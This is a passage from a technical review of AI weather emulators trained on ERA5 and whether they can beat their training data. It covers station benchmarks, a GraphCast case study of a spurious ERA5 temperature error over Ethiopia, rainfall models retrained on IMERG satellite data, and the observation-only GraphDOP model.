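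If so, AIFS should have less of an advantage in wind over land, where ERA5 has no station readings to correct its winds. The evidence is mixed. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared sets of 50 forecasts from AIFS and the IFS at 9,246 stations from July to November 2025. The IFS predicted 10-metre wind substantially better at every lead time from one to 15 days. Statistical correction based on past station readings closed much of the gap, so much of it came from systematic errors in the forecasts' average or spread.

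Lang and colleagues, however, found lower wind errors for AIFS than for the IFS at stations in the Northern Hemisphere in 2022. They compared single forecasts by squared error, which favours AIFS's smoother fields. The IFS has a finer grid, with points 9 km apart compared with about 30 km for AIFS, which helps it near hills and coasts regardless of AIFS's training data. An early version of AIFS with a 100 km grid, approximately, was almost as good as the current version in the upper air but much worse at the surface stations.

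For temperature at 100 hPa (about 16 km up) in the northern extratropics, Lang and colleagues found that AIFS was worse than the IFS when scored against ECMWF's analyses, but better when scored against balloon measurements. They did not score the analyses against the balloon measurements, which ECMWF assimilates.

Surface stations are also least useful at short lead times, when an emulator has the best chance of rivalling ERA5. Haiden compared temperature errors measured against stations with those measured against analyses at the same places. At short lead times, most of the error measured against stations comes from the mismatch between the station and the grid. Errors in the forecast itself become the larger part only later.

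### How benchmarks filter station readings

Several groups have released large sets of station data for testing weather models. They first have to remove faulty readings, and some ways of doing this favour ERA5. *WeatherReal* (Jin, Weyn and colleagues, 2024) discards temperature and pressure readings that differ from ERA5 by much more than is usual for that station. This catches broken sensors, but it can also discard accurate readings of weather that ERA5 missed.

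*RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces suspicious readings with ERA5's values. The benchmark covers 11,539 stations in 2025. It replaces a temperature reading if it is more than six times ERA5's value in degrees Celsius. This rule would replace a reading of 2 °C where ERA5 has 0.3 °C, although a difference of 1.7 °C is ordinary. Near freezing, the rule therefore makes ERA5 and any model that imitates it look more accurate than they are.

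*WIND-Bench* (Bazlen, Buster and colleagues, 2026) filters station readings without relying on ERA5. It checks data from 42,348 American stations for 2021 to 2025 against two-hour forecasts from HRRR, a US model with grid points 3 km apart. It doesn't compare neighbouring stations, as is common, because that can reject real high winds in the mountains. HRRR itself underestimates nearly all winds above 20 m/s in Colorado and Wyoming, but the limits are loose enough that a single wind reading fails the direct comparison only if it differs from HRRR by more than 45 m/s.

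Instrument height is harder to deal with. One American network typically measures wind 6.1 metres above the ground, airport stations measure it at 8 to 10 metres, and some networks do not report the height. Wind is usually weaker closer to the ground, so a model that correctly predicts the 10-metre wind will appear to overestimate wind speed at many of these stations.

### Students that come close to beating their reanalysis

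None of these studies shows convincingly that a model trained only on a reanalysis is more accurate than that reanalysis against independent measurements. FourCastNet's low rainfall error is not convincing evidence, because a forecast of no rain had an even lower error. The lack of a convincing case is only weak evidence that emulators cannot surpass ERA5, because few studies compare both with the same measurements. Those that do mostly concern near-surface wind, where both may miss the same local effects.

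The closest large-scale result comes from the station data of Li and colleagues. ERA5's typical error at the stations was 2.14 °C for temperature and 2.14 hPa for sea-level pressure. Seven AI models, forecasting one day ahead, all did worse than ERA5 on temperature, with errors of 2.28 to 2.67 °C. Their pressure errors were 2.09 to 2.19 hPa, and four of the seven did slightly better than ERA5. This is surprising because ERA5 assimilates pressure readings from surface stations, which should have helped its score. The filter doesn't explain this result, because its limit for pressure is so high that it would replace almost nothing.

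The forecasts started from ECMWF's newer operational analyses, not from ERA5, and several of the models, including AIFS and Aurora, had trained on operational data. Their advantage over ERA5 may therefore come from better training data and better starting states. Pangu-Weather, which had not trained on operational data, had an error of 2.19 hPa, higher than ERA5's. The largest advantage over ERA5 was only 0.05 hPa, a difference that could also come from how the researchers averaged the errors. A fairer test would score the operational analyses at the same stations and use ERA5 states to start forecasts from models trained only on ERA5.

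(The wind figures in the same benchmark invite a false comparison. ERA5's error of 1.97 m/s is for wind speed, while the forecasts' errors are for the east–west and north–south components separately.)

*Deep learning model emulators for marine biogeochemistry forecasting from days to decades* (2026) compares two kinds of neural network, trained on an ocean reanalysis, with the simulator used to produce that reanalysis. The networks' seven-year forecasts, started from the reanalysis in January 2019, were much closer to satellite observations than the simulator's. The simulator has known seasonal biases, which data assimilation corrects in the reanalysis, and the networks learned the corrected seasons. However, the reanalysis had assimilated the same satellite observations, so this comparison could not show whether the networks had surpassed the reanalysis.

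Models that also learn from measurements, including those trained on satellite rainfall, are a separate case, because any advantage over a reanalysis could come from the extra data. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) adds raw observations to a global AI model. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) presents ObsCast, which also learns from station data. The paper tests ObsCast's estimates of current conditions in Europe on stations kept out of training, with ECMWF's operational analysis as the baseline. The same test design would work well for an emulator trained only on ERA5.

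*Physically Consistent Global Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Machine Learning in Latent Space* (2025) describes L4DVar, a system that assimilates observations into a compressed description of the atmosphere learned by a neural network. L4DVar's analyses had slightly larger errors than ERA5's when tested against observations withheld from L4DVar. But ERA5 had used far more observations, including the withheld ones, so L4DVar may be closer to ERA5 in accuracy than this test suggests, and could even be more accurate.

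## A case report: GraphCast and a recurring error over Ethiopia

Christensen and colleagues accidentally found the best-documented case of an emulator coming closer to the real atmosphere than ERA5. They wanted to know whether GraphCast behaves in a physically sensible way, so they examined its errors in the first six hours of a forecast. They started a forecast from ERA5 every six hours from January 2014 to December 2016 and subtracted ERA5's 2-metre temperature from GraphCast's. They chose this variable because GraphCast's training loss gives it as much weight as an upper-air variable across all 37 levels combined.

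A statistical search for recurring patterns in the differences found one over the Ethiopian Highlands. On some mornings, GraphCast was up to 5 K colder than ERA5 over an area about 1,000 km across, centred on Addis Ababa. This happened on 23 and 25 January 2016, for example, but not on the days around them. ERA5's maps for those two mornings look unremarkable. They show Ethiopia warmer than usual, but Saudi Arabia and Mozambique had equally ordinary warm spells, and GraphCast agreed with ERA5 about those.

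The researchers averaged the difference over a 6-by-6-degree box and counted every case below −1.5 K as an event. They also ran forecasts for four earlier years. The table gives the percentage of dates with an event at 06 UTC and at 00 UTC, the next most common time. At 12 and 18 UTC, the percentage never exceeded 0.3%.

| Period | Events at 06 UTC | Events at 00 UTC |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8.0% | 1.1% |
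| 1990 | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| 2000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2010 | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 2014–16 | 7.2% | 1.5% |

Nearly all the events occur at 06 UTC (9 a.m. in Ethiopia). The rate of about 7% holds only for 1980 and 2014–16, although the study's abstract gives it for the whole record.

### Weather, model or data

When Christensen and colleagues plotted morning temperatures from ERA5 and GraphCast, ERA5's jumped up and back down from one day to the next, while GraphCast's did not. ECMWF's daily forecasting system showed the same difference between its analysis, which jumped as ERA5 did, and its background forecast, which the IFS makes before the new readings come in and which stayed close to GraphCast. This makes it less likely that a brief weather event warmed the highlands on these mornings and GraphCast failed to predict it.

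The agreement between GraphCast and the IFS is weaker evidence than it seems, because both would have been wrong about an event that is hard to forecast. GraphCast also learned from data that the IFS helped to produce, so the two may make the same errors. The IFS has also produced false temperatures. A presentation by ECMWF (2026) shows "cold bubbles" from June 2019, which were small areas of recent rain where the forecast 2-metre temperature was up to 10 °C below that of the ground.

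Other variables gave better evidence. The researchers compared evaporation, cloud, radiation, rain, humidity and upper-air temperature on mornings with and without the jump, and found no significant difference. Ground surface temperature did not jump either. Real warming of several degrees across 1,000 km would be very unlikely to affect only the air two metres above the ground. But these fields all come from ERA5 too, and the IFS computes several of them with little correction from observations, so they might also lack an event that the IFS missed. The question remained open until three ECMWF scientists on the team found the cause in the station reports.

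### How ERA5 estimates temperature near the ground

The IFS does not predict the temperature at two metres directly. As Ingleby, Arduini and colleagues, in *Improved two-metre temperature forecasts in the 2024 upgrade*, explain, it interpolates between the ground surface and the lowest level of the model. In ERA5, a separate scheme then corrects the result with station readings, four times a day. This scheme, optimal interpolation, is much simpler than 4D-Var. It works as follows:

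1. Interpolate the background forecast to each station and subtract it from the reading there. The result is the station's departure.
2. Reject any reading with a departure of more than 7.5 K.
3. Correct each grid point by a weighted sum of the departures at the 50 nearest stations.

The weights depend on the error sizes assumed in the scheme. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* gives 1.5 K for the background and 2 K for a reading. The rejection limit is three times the two combined, 3 × √(1.5² + 2²) = 7.5 K. The limit has to be wide because representativeness error can be large in the mountains.

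A lone station has a weight of 1.5²/(1.5² + 2²) = 0.36, so a reading 5 K above the background warms the analysis there by 1.8 K. At a distance of r km and the same height, the correction is smaller by the factor

exp(−½ (r/300)²),

which is 61% at 300 km and 14% at 600 km. One reading can therefore affect a very large area unless others are near enough to compete with it. (These values come from documentation for newer versions of the IFS, though Christensen and colleagues use them to describe ERA5. One detail may differ. The documentation adjusts for the height difference between station and model, whereas Ingleby and colleagues list such an adjustment among the changes for 2024.)

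Over Europe, where stations are plentiful, the scheme works well enough to make ERA5 good training data. Karmouche and colleagues credit it with part of AIFS's advantage in winter temperatures. Ethiopia has far fewer stations, so the scheme typically has 20 to 30 readings for an area of about 700 by 700 km.

### Noon readings in a morning analysis

The error came from the timing of the station reports, though Christensen and colleagues first suspected that the stations were too far apart. A cluster of Ethiopian stations often sends no reading at 06 UTC but sends one at 09 UTC, which is noon local time. The scheme accepts readings up to three hours from the analysis time, but it has a background forecast only for 06 UTC. It therefore compares a noon temperature with a forecast for 9 a.m. and treats the warming in between as forecast error.

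Many of these stations also report at 03 UTC, which is as close to 06 UTC as the local noon reading is. When two readings are equally close, the scheme uses the later one, which here is the noon reading. This is why the error always makes ERA5 too warm.

On most days, the rejection limit catches the mistake, but it lets through some errors almost as large as those it catches. Suppose the forecast for 9 a.m. is 16 °C and the stations report 25 °C at noon. The departure is 9 K, and the scheme discards the readings. If the day warms more slowly and the stations report 23 °C, the departure is 7 K, and the scheme accepts the readings.

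With the weights above, a single late reading that is 7 K too warm would raise the analysis by 0.36 × 7 = 2.5 K. Five such readings from stations close together have a combined weight of 0.74 and would raise it by 5.2 K, about as much as the largest jumps in ERA5. If another 20 stations nearby reported on time and agreed with the forecast, the rise would be only 1.3 K, so late readings distort the analysis most where there are few punctual ones nearby.

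4D-Var avoids this mistake because it compares each observation with the forecast for the time of the observation. The late readings are accurate measurements of the temperature at noon, but ERA5 would have been closer to the truth at 9 a.m. without them. On these mornings the state claim almost certainly holds, meaning that GraphCast's output was nearer to the real temperature than its training target was. But this is little evidence of GraphCast's skill, since the IFS background forecast was nearer too, and any reasonable forecast that did not use the noon readings would also have been. The study also does not include a rerun of the scheme without the noon readings, which would show exactly how much of each jump they cause.

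### What GraphCast inherited

The false warmth was among GraphCast's targets throughout its training. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average target, so GraphCast should be slightly too warm every morning if its inputs don't indicate when a late reading will slip through. A rough calculation, which Christensen and colleagues do not make, puts this bias at 0.07 × 3 K, or about 0.2 K, because the jumps are typically about 3 K and occur on about 7% of mornings. The average rate over the five sampled periods is only 4.4%, which would give 0.13 K.

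Christensen and colleagues looked for this bias by comparing GraphCast with ERA5 on mornings without an error event. GraphCast was 0.14 K too warm over the Ethiopian box, about what full hedging would produce.

This makes it hard to conclude that GraphCast recognised the error. Christensen and colleagues conclude that it has "largely ignored" the false jumps, and its forecasts for those mornings do lack them. They also note that the error is somewhat more likely on days with a small daily temperature range, so it is not purely random. They take this as a hint that GraphCast could detect that the 2-metre temperature was inconsistent with the air above. But a network that merely averaged its targets would produce the same forecasts if its inputs contained little information about which mornings were affected. That was probably the case, since cloud and radiation were no different on those mornings.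 One could test whether GraphCast had learned when the error is likely by sorting the unaffected mornings by daily temperature range. If it had, its forecasts would be warmer on days with a small range.

The 0.14 K bias also may not come from the error at all, since other parts of Africa have biases of similar size. To judge how unusual Ethiopia is, the researchers placed a million boxes of the same size at random around the world, discarded those containing any ocean, and calculated GraphCast's bias at 06 UTC in the remaining 186,000 or so. Ethiopia's bias was at the 98.8th percentile. GraphCast is slightly too cold over land on average at that hour, so Ethiopia's bias is more than 0.14 K above the average. If the biases are roughly normally distributed, the reported percentiles imply that the average is near −0.04 K and Ethiopia is about 0.18 K above it.

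The boxes overlap heavily, though. Only a few hundred would fit side by side on the world's land, so a handful of other regions have a warmer bias than Ethiopia. About one box in ten has a bias at least as large as Ethiopia's, warm or cold. The comparison also mixes times of day, because 06 UTC is mid-morning in Ethiopia and night in the Americas, and a model's temperature bias can change with the hour. Hedging is favoured as the explanation because the researchers had a reason to expect a warm bias rather than a cold one, and the size of the bias fits. The threshold of −1.5 K may hide some of the effect, because mornings with smaller jumps stayed in the sample and made GraphCast look colder than it was.

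Christensen and colleagues chose the years 2014 to 2016 from GraphCast's training period to see how the network handles data it has already learned from. If it had memorised those mornings, it would have reproduced the jumps and the error would have stayed hidden. It did not reproduce them, which is direct evidence against memorisation in this region. But the study covers only one region and one emulator, and nobody has retrained GraphCast on corrected temperatures to see whether the warm bias goes away.

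### Forecasts that start from the error

An error in the starting state can also carry over into an emulator's forecast. Christensen and colleagues checked GraphCast's six-hour forecasts from 06 UTC to 12 UTC, when ERA5 rarely has the error. The forecasts were on average 0.045 K too cold when they started without the false warmth, and 0.15 K too cold when they started with it.

The difference of about 0.1 K is about a thirtieth of the 3 K error in the starting state and has the opposite sign. GraphCast evidently relies little on the previous 2-metre temperature to predict the next one. It also receives the temperature of the air above, which did not jump, and the state from six hours earlier, which is nearly always free of the error. These conditions are favourable for a student model. An error that is gone by the next time step cannot appear in both input and target, unlike biases that persist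 from one assimilation window to the next.

The 0.1 K may not come from the faulty starting state. The error is more likely on days with a small temperature range, and GraphCast might be slightly too cold on such days whatever state it starts from. Running each of these forecasts twice, once as before and once with only the 2-metre temperature corrected, would distinguish between the two explanations.

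### Giving doubtful data less weight

Christensen and colleagues suggest that developers use ERA5's own uncertainty estimates to give doubtful values less weight in training. The estimate for a given moment is the spread among the parallel assimilation runs. The spread was somewhat informative in Addis Ababa, where larger differences between GraphCast and ERA5 were more common on dates with a larger spread. In Nairobi, outside the affected region, there was no clear relationship between the spread and these differences.

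But the spread was far too small. On the 10% of mornings with the largest differences in Addis Ababa, the typical difference was 3.0 K but the spread was only 0.51 K, compared with about 0.45 K on other mornings. If developers weighted each value by the inverse square of its spread, a common choice, those mornings would still have (0.45/0.51)² = 78% of the weight of the others. At an error rate of 7%, full hedging would fall only from 0.21 K to 0.17 K. If the spread on those mornings had been 3.0 K, their weight would be about 2% and the hedging would nearly disappear.

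The spread probably stays small because the parallel runs receive the same late reports. When all of them accept a noon reading, they all become too warm together. Some runs would accept it and others reject it only if the departure were close to 7.5 K. The problem extends well beyond Ethiopia, as Ingleby and colleagues report that ECMWF's parallel runs have long had too little spread near the surface, especially over snow. Since the spread mostly reflects random error, weighting by it would do little against a persistent bias anywhere.

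A cruder option is to reduce the weight of 2-metre temperature everywhere. Christensen and colleagues point out that the large weight improved GraphCast's overall skill, but that 2-metre temperature is more exposed to faulty data than the upper-air fields, because it comes from a simple surface scheme while 4D-Var constrains those fields comparatively well. With a lower weight, the emulator would also learn less from the good readings over Europe.

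### Correcting the source

Repairing the targets would be simpler. Christensen and colleagues propose comparing each reading with a background forecast for the hour it was taken. They also suggest using all readings within three hours of the analysis time, with less weight for those further from it. With readings from both 03 and 09 UTC, the morning chill and the noon warmth would largely offset each other. The most thorough solution would be to use 4D-Var to produce the 2-metre temperature.

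Since the 2024 upgrade, ECMWF's 4D-Var has used 2-metre temperature readings, but the separate surface scheme still exists, and ECMWF's 2026 documentation still describes a preference for the closest and more recent report. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that the successor to ERA5 will keep optimal interpolation for some surface variables. It will also take in many more station reports, which should help in sparse regions. We won't know whether the Ethiopian error is gone until ECMWF publishes the first data, which it expects to do towards the end of 2027. Emulators trained on ERA5 in the meantime will still learn from the false temperatures.

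### Emulators as error detectors

The Ethiopian error had been in one of the most popular variables in ERA5, a dataset with over 200,000 users, according to Bell (2026), in *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF*. Christensen and colleagues recommend searching for other errors the same way, by running short emulator forecasts and looking for sudden, local disagreements with the reanalysis. ECMWF can already do this with its own background forecasts, which showed the Ethiopian jumps just as clearly. People without those forecasts can use an emulator, which runs fast enough to check decades of data. Some errors can be found without either kind of forecast. ECMWF discovered that doubtful snow readings had been entering ERA5 when their effects became noticeable in 2021.

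The method works best for rare errors. Suppose an error of 3 K affects a share p of otherwise similar mornings, and the emulator outputs the average target. It then differs from ERA5 by 3(1 − p) K on the bad mornings and by 3p K, in the other direction, on the good ones. For p = 7%, the differences are 2.8 K and 0.2 K, so the bad mornings stand out. For p = 50%, both are 1.5 K, and their size doesn't show which mornings are wrong. For p = 95%, the emulator is close to ERA5 on the bad mornings and almost 3 K away on the few good ones, so a search for large disagreements would flag the days when ERA5 is right. A constant error produces no disagreement. This check would therefore miss the errors in the Antarctic winds that Guk studied, where GraphCast follows ERA5 closely and ERA5 departs from the measurements.

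Large disagreements can also come from errors in the emulator. Two members of the Ethiopian study's team worked on another study that used the same subtraction and reached the opposite conclusion. Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2026), in *Role of the ocean for fast atmospheric evolution revealed by machine learning*, compared GraphCast's 24-hour forecasts of 2-metre temperature with ERA5 over the sea, for the Junes and Decembers of 2004 to 2013. GraphCast receives no information about the ocean. It appears to have learned the usual sea temperature for each time of year, but it cannot detect when the water is warmer than usual and heats the air more. In most regions where the forecast error was clearly related to sea temperature, GraphCast's forecasts were too cold when the sea was warm.

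These differences are probably errors in GraphCast rather than ERA5, because ERA5 takes account of the sea temperature and GraphCast does not. The effect is small overall. When Antonio and colleagues predicted GraphCast's errors from sea-surface conditions and subtracted the prediction, the total error fell by 1%. But the differences recur in particular places and seasons, as a fault in the data might, so a search for faults in ERA5 could still have raised suspicion about regions such as the tropical eastern Pacific.

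The same caution applies to the maps for 1980 and 1990. They show many more disagreements outside Ethiopia than the maps for recent years, and Christensen and colleagues think these may be worth investigating. Some may be errors in ERA5, which had far fewer observations in its early years. But GraphCast's forecasts for those years were probably worse too, because they started from poorer initial states.

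The factors that predict a disagreement are a more useful clue than its size. Over the ocean, the disagreement depends on water temperature, which affects the air, while over Ethiopia it depends on the hour when a few stations file their reports, which has no effect on the air.

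## Experiments that change the training target

The most direct way to test whether a model inherited an error from its training data is to replace the training target. If researchers train the same network twice, changing only the target, and the error appears in only one of the trained models, the target caused it. Nobody has retrained GraphCast on corrected Ethiopian temperatures.

For students trained with squared error, the average-target result shows why this works. Let b₁(x) and b₂(x) be the average errors of the two targets for inputs x. Each ideal student outputs the average truth plus its own target's average error, so

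f₁(x) − f₂(x) = b₁(x) − b₂(x).

Subtracting one student's output from the other's cancels the true value, so the effect of the choice of target can be measured without knowing the truth. If one teacher's afternoon rain is 0.3 mm an hour too heavy and the other's is 0.1 mm too heavy, the students differ by 0.2 mm an hour. They would differ by the same amount if the first teacher were right and the second were 0.2 mm too light, so finding out which teacher is wrong still requires independent measurements. Any error the teachers share stays in both students, so comparing the students doesn't reveal it.

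Most comparisons of AI models vary the model and keep the training target fixed. In *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, the AI part of every model trains only on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014, and ERA5 is also the reference. This design can reveal errors that particular models add, but not errors that they all inherit from ERA5. Rainfall is the best variable for experiments that change the target instead, because ERA5's rainfall has well-known faults and satellites provide an alternative record.

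### ERA5's errors in the amount and timing of rain

The IFS calculates rain with two simplified schemes, one for showers and thunderstorms too small for its grid and one for clouds in air that rises over larger areas. The first scheme sets off showers too early in the day and makes them too weak. Moreno and Durran (2026), in *Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations to Generate Accurate Precipitation*, review the consequences for ERA5, which has too much light rain and represents extreme rain poorly. Its largest errors follow the tropical rain belt north and south with the seasons.

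Over land, rain in ERA5 peaks one to two hours earlier than in satellite data, and the daily peak is too strong. Around Indonesia and its neighbours, the error is large enough to put ERA5's evening rainfall over land on the wrong side of the daily average.

ERA5's error in heavy rain depends on the size of the area over which the rain is averaged. ERA5 has too little heavy rain compared with individual stations, especially in the tropics. But *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari, 2026) found that when ERA5 was averaged over two-degree grid cells, its heavy rain over land was only slightly too rare and agreed fairly well with satellite and gauge products.

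The usual alternative is IMERG, a NASA product that combines microwave and infrared satellite measurements with rain gauge readings. It gives an estimate for every half hour since 2000.

### One network with two rainfall targets

Moreno and Durran trained a U-Net to estimate rainfall over a three-hour period from 13 ERA5 fields at its start and end. The fields include temperature, wind, humidity and the heights of pressure surfaces, but no rain or cloud water. They trained two versions of this student network, one on ERA5's rainfall and the other on IMERG's. The inputs were the same, so both students received any errors in ERA5's temperature and humidity. Apart from the target, the main difference was the training period, which ran from 1980 to 2018 for the ERA5 student and from 2000 to 2018 for the IMERG student. The tests covered 2022 to 2024.

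The ERA5 student reproduced its teacher closely. At most places, its three-hour totals had a correlation above 0.9 with ERA5's. It reached about 0.94 out of 1 on a score based on sorting each location's days into dry, light rain and heavy rain. The true average over a grid cell would score only about 0.72 against single rain gauges inside the cell. Moreno and Durran point out that it could be hard to tell from gauges whether ERA5 or its student was better.

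This close fit means that ERA5's rainfall, including its errors, is almost a fixed function of the large-scale weather, which makes sense because the IFS calculated the rain from that weather. Nearly all of ERA5's rainfall error at this scale is therefore b(x), the predictable part in the earlier calculation. A student inherits that part in full, and averaging can remove very little of the error.

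The IMERG student matched its teacher less closely. Moreno and Durran think more inputs or a better network could improve the match. But part of the gap is probably permanent, because IMERG contains random measurement errors and the large-scale weather does not fully determine where a shower falls.

Changing the training target largely corrected the time of day at which rainfall peaked. Over land, the IMERG student's daily peak was close to IMERG's in timing and strength, although its inputs still came from ERA5. The early peak in ERA5's rainfall therefore comes mainly from how the IFS calculates rain. If the inputs also have timing errors, the network learned to compensate for them.

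The student did less well on the heaviest rain. In a typhoon over the South China Sea and a flood in Brazil, its area of extreme rain was smaller than IMERG's, and ERA5 did slightly better in the highest category. The training objective may cause this error, in which case replacing the target would not remove it. The network trains on the logarithm of the rainfall, with extra weight on heavy rain. If 1 mm and 9 mm are equally likely for the same inputs, the best output under this loss is about 3.6 mm, compared with 5 mm for ordinary squared error.

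### A check against American radar and gauges

The IMERG student would be expected to agree with IMERG better than ERA5 does, so Moreno and Durran also used Stage IV, an American rainfall analysis made from radar and rain gauges, as a reference over the central and eastern United States and the higher ground to the west. They compared ERA5, IMERG and the IMERG student by how often each correctly showed daily rain above 5, 10 and 20 mm, and how often it gave a false alarm. These measures avoid a problem with squared error, which rewards forecasts of no rain and had made FourCastNet's rainfall result hard to interpret.

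In summer, IMERG came first, its student second and ERA5 third. Moreno and Durran report the same order overall. In winter all three were close, with ERA5 slightly ahead of IMERG and the student slightly behind IMERG.

The summer result may understate the student's lead over ERA5, because ERA5 assimilates combined radar and gauge estimates over the United States, which should bring it closer to Stage IV. But IMERG uses rain gauge data, and if Stage IV used some of the same gauges, IMERG and its student would look better than they are.

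The student beat ERA5 on summer rainfall, but it had learned rainfall from satellite data. It did not beat the satellites, which observed the rain itself, while the student had to infer it from the surrounding weather. The student therefore improved on ERA5 by learning from better data, not by surpassing its teacher.

The one possible exception was the high ground in the west, where the student's rainfall was slightly better correlated with Stage IV than IMERG's was. IMERG has known problems over mountains, and ERA5's wind and humidity contain information about where moist air rises over them. The student could have learned the link between rising air and rain where IMERG is reliable and applied it where IMERG is not, much as theory suggests an emulator might do over sparsely observed oceans. But the difference was small, and both the student and IMERG did poorly in this region.

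### What IMERG gets wrong

A student trained on IMERG learns IMERG's predictable errors instead of ERA5's. Compared with Stage IV, IMERG is somewhat too wet in the central and eastern United States and too dry over the western mountains. It is also unreliable over ice and snow, and less complete beyond 70 degrees latitude. Moreno and Durran cite research in which ERA5 tended to do better than IMERG in cold conditions, which fits their winter result.

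*Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2024) reports that IMERG's calibration can also lead to too little light rain and too much heavy rain. The IMERG student has less light rain than ERA5, which has too much, but it may now have too little, and comparing it with IMERG would not reveal this.

### NeuralGCM with satellite rainfall

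Yuval and colleagues at Google used IMERG to train NeuralGCM, a complete atmospheric model. It solves the equations for large-scale air motion on a grid with points roughly 300 km apart and uses neural networks for processes the grid cannot represent. They trained it on data from 2001 to 2018, with IMERG as the target for six-hour rainfall and ERA5 for temperature, wind, humidity, clouds and evaporation.

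Training on both ERA5 and IMERG creates a conflict because water has to balance. Suppose ERA5 has 4 mm of evaporation in a day and its winds bring in another 3 mm of moisture. If the amount of water in the air stays the same, 7 mm of rain must fall. If IMERG reports 5 mm, a model that conserves water cannot match both datasets. Yuval and colleagues gave humidity less weight in the loss, and justified this by noting that ERA5's humidity also differs from measurements. The new rainfall target therefore also affected what the model learned about humidity.

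They ran 37 simulations of 20 years each, supplying only observed sea temperatures and sea ice. The table shows the mean absolute error in average rainfall for 2002 to 2014, in millimetres per day, relative to IMERG. The conventional climate models also used observed sea temperatures.

| | Land and ocean | Land | Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, 37 runs | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Conventional climate models, 37 runs | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

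NeuralGCM and ERA5 had similar errors in average rainfall. That is a good result for NeuralGCM, because it ran freely for two decades while observations kept correcting ERA5. But it does not show that NeuralGCM surpassed ERA5, and the errors were measured against NeuralGCM's training target.

NeuralGCM's rainfall on the wettest day of each year was closer to IMERG than ERA5's was. Over land, its error was 38 to 54% lower than the errors of three conventional models and 25% higher than that of GPCP, another rainfall product based on observations. The difference between GPCP and IMERG gives an idea of how uncertain the observations are. NeuralGCM still underestimated the most extreme rain.

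In summer, NeuralGCM's rain also peaked closer to the right time of day than ERA5's, and the size of its daily swing was closer to IMERG's. Within each six-hour period, however, its rainfall oscillated unrealistically, especially on the first day of a forecast. This is probably because the network trained on six-hour totals, which don't show how the rain was spread within each period.

In weather forecasts, NeuralGCM predicted rain better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for all 15 days tested in 2020, on several scores measured against IMERG. It was also better when measured against daily GPCP totals, which it had not trained on. Its forecasts of other variables were worse than ECMWF's, as Yuval and colleagues expected given its coarse grid. Its advantage for rain therefore cannot come from better weather prediction in general, and training on IMERG is the most plausible explanation.

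Yuval and colleagues had to change the model as well as the target, because the original NeuralGCM, trained only on ERA5, calculated rain minus evaporation and had no separate rainfall output. Their experiment is therefore not a controlled test of the target, and Moreno and Durran's pair of students is a cleaner one.

### Predicting the start of the Indian monsoon

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compared how well six AI models and the IFS predict the local start of the rainy season, which matters to Indian farmers. NeuralGCM was the only AI model with IMERG as its rainfall target. The other five, including GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS, learned rainfall from ERA5, and AIFS also trained on operational data.

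The reference was a rainfall map from 1,380 Indian gauges, so neither target had an advantage by definition. In June, both ERA5 and IMERG are too dry in the north-west of India and too wet in the south-east, but IMERG's errors are smaller. Since the two products err in similar places, changing from one to the other would remove only part of the error. (MAUSAM had found that AI rainfall forecasts agreed better with ERA5 than with Indian gauges.)

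Up to 15 days ahead, most models predicted the start date with errors about two days smaller than a forecast that always gave the historical average. NeuralGCM did well but was not clearly the best. GenCast, which learned rainfall from ERA5, remained useful for about three weeks on all three measures of single forecasts. GraphCast also learned rainfall from ERA5, but it was among the weakest models at long lead times. Because models trained on ERA5 ranked near both the top and the bottom, something other than the rainfall target must explain much of the ranking.

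There is also only one start date a year, so 2019 to 2024 has just six. Masiwal and colleagues conclude that the sample is too small for a definitive ranking. They define the monsoon's start by five-day rainfall over areas four degrees wide, so the timing errors that IMERG corrects best would hardly matter. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers forecasts that blended NeuralGCM and AIFS with historical rainfall statistics.

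### GraphDOP, a model that learns only from instruments

IMERG replaces one of ERA5's variables, but developers can also train a model without any reanalysis. *GraphDOP* (2024) introduced an ECMWF model for direct observation prediction (DOP), which trains and runs on observations alone. The model takes in 12 hours of readings from satellites, weather stations, balloons and other instruments, and its targets are the readings from the next 12 hours, at the places and times where the instruments made them.

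In between, the network turns the readings into about a thousand numbers at each point of a one-degree grid and steps them forward three hours at a time. Nobody specifies what these numbers mean, but to predict both a balloon's temperature and a satellite's radiance from them, the network has to represent something about the atmosphere that affects both. *Learning from Nature* (Lean, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the network does this with a single internal description shared across the different types of observation. After training, the network can output a value for any location, including places without instruments, so it can produce a complete map.

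*AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphDOP's forecasts for June 2022 with measurements, and with IFS forecasts at the same resolution. At the start of the forecast, GraphDOP's typical error for 2-metre temperature in the northern extratropics was 1.8 K, compared with 2.4 K for the IFS. Its advantage lasted until day 4 for temperature and until day 10 for 10-metre wind. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was better. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, which the paper attributes partly to a lack of observations of winter conditions such as snow.

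Some of GraphDOP's surface advantage may come from learning how stations typically differ from the average over a grid box, rather than from predicting the weather better. GraphDOP trains on station readings, whereas the IFS predicts the grid-box average. An AIFS forecast corrected with past station readings would be a fairer comparison. The result supports the forecast claim for surface weather, but it does not test the state claim because Boucher and colleagues did not score ERA5 on these measurements.

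A later talk, *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026), reports that GraphDOP's errors also grow faster than those of conventional forecasts. By then, a prototype was producing forecasts every day, ten minutes after the last observations came in. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), published in November, presented real-time forecasts that captured significant weather events without using an analysis.

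### A 42-year reanalysis made from observations

AIFS-DOP applies the same idea to ECMWF's newer AIFS. In the first tests, described in the April talk, the researchers put observations onto a one-degree grid and left the gaps empty. The network received two such grids, six hours apart, and predicted the next one. This seemed to slow the growth of errors, even with a much reduced set of observations.

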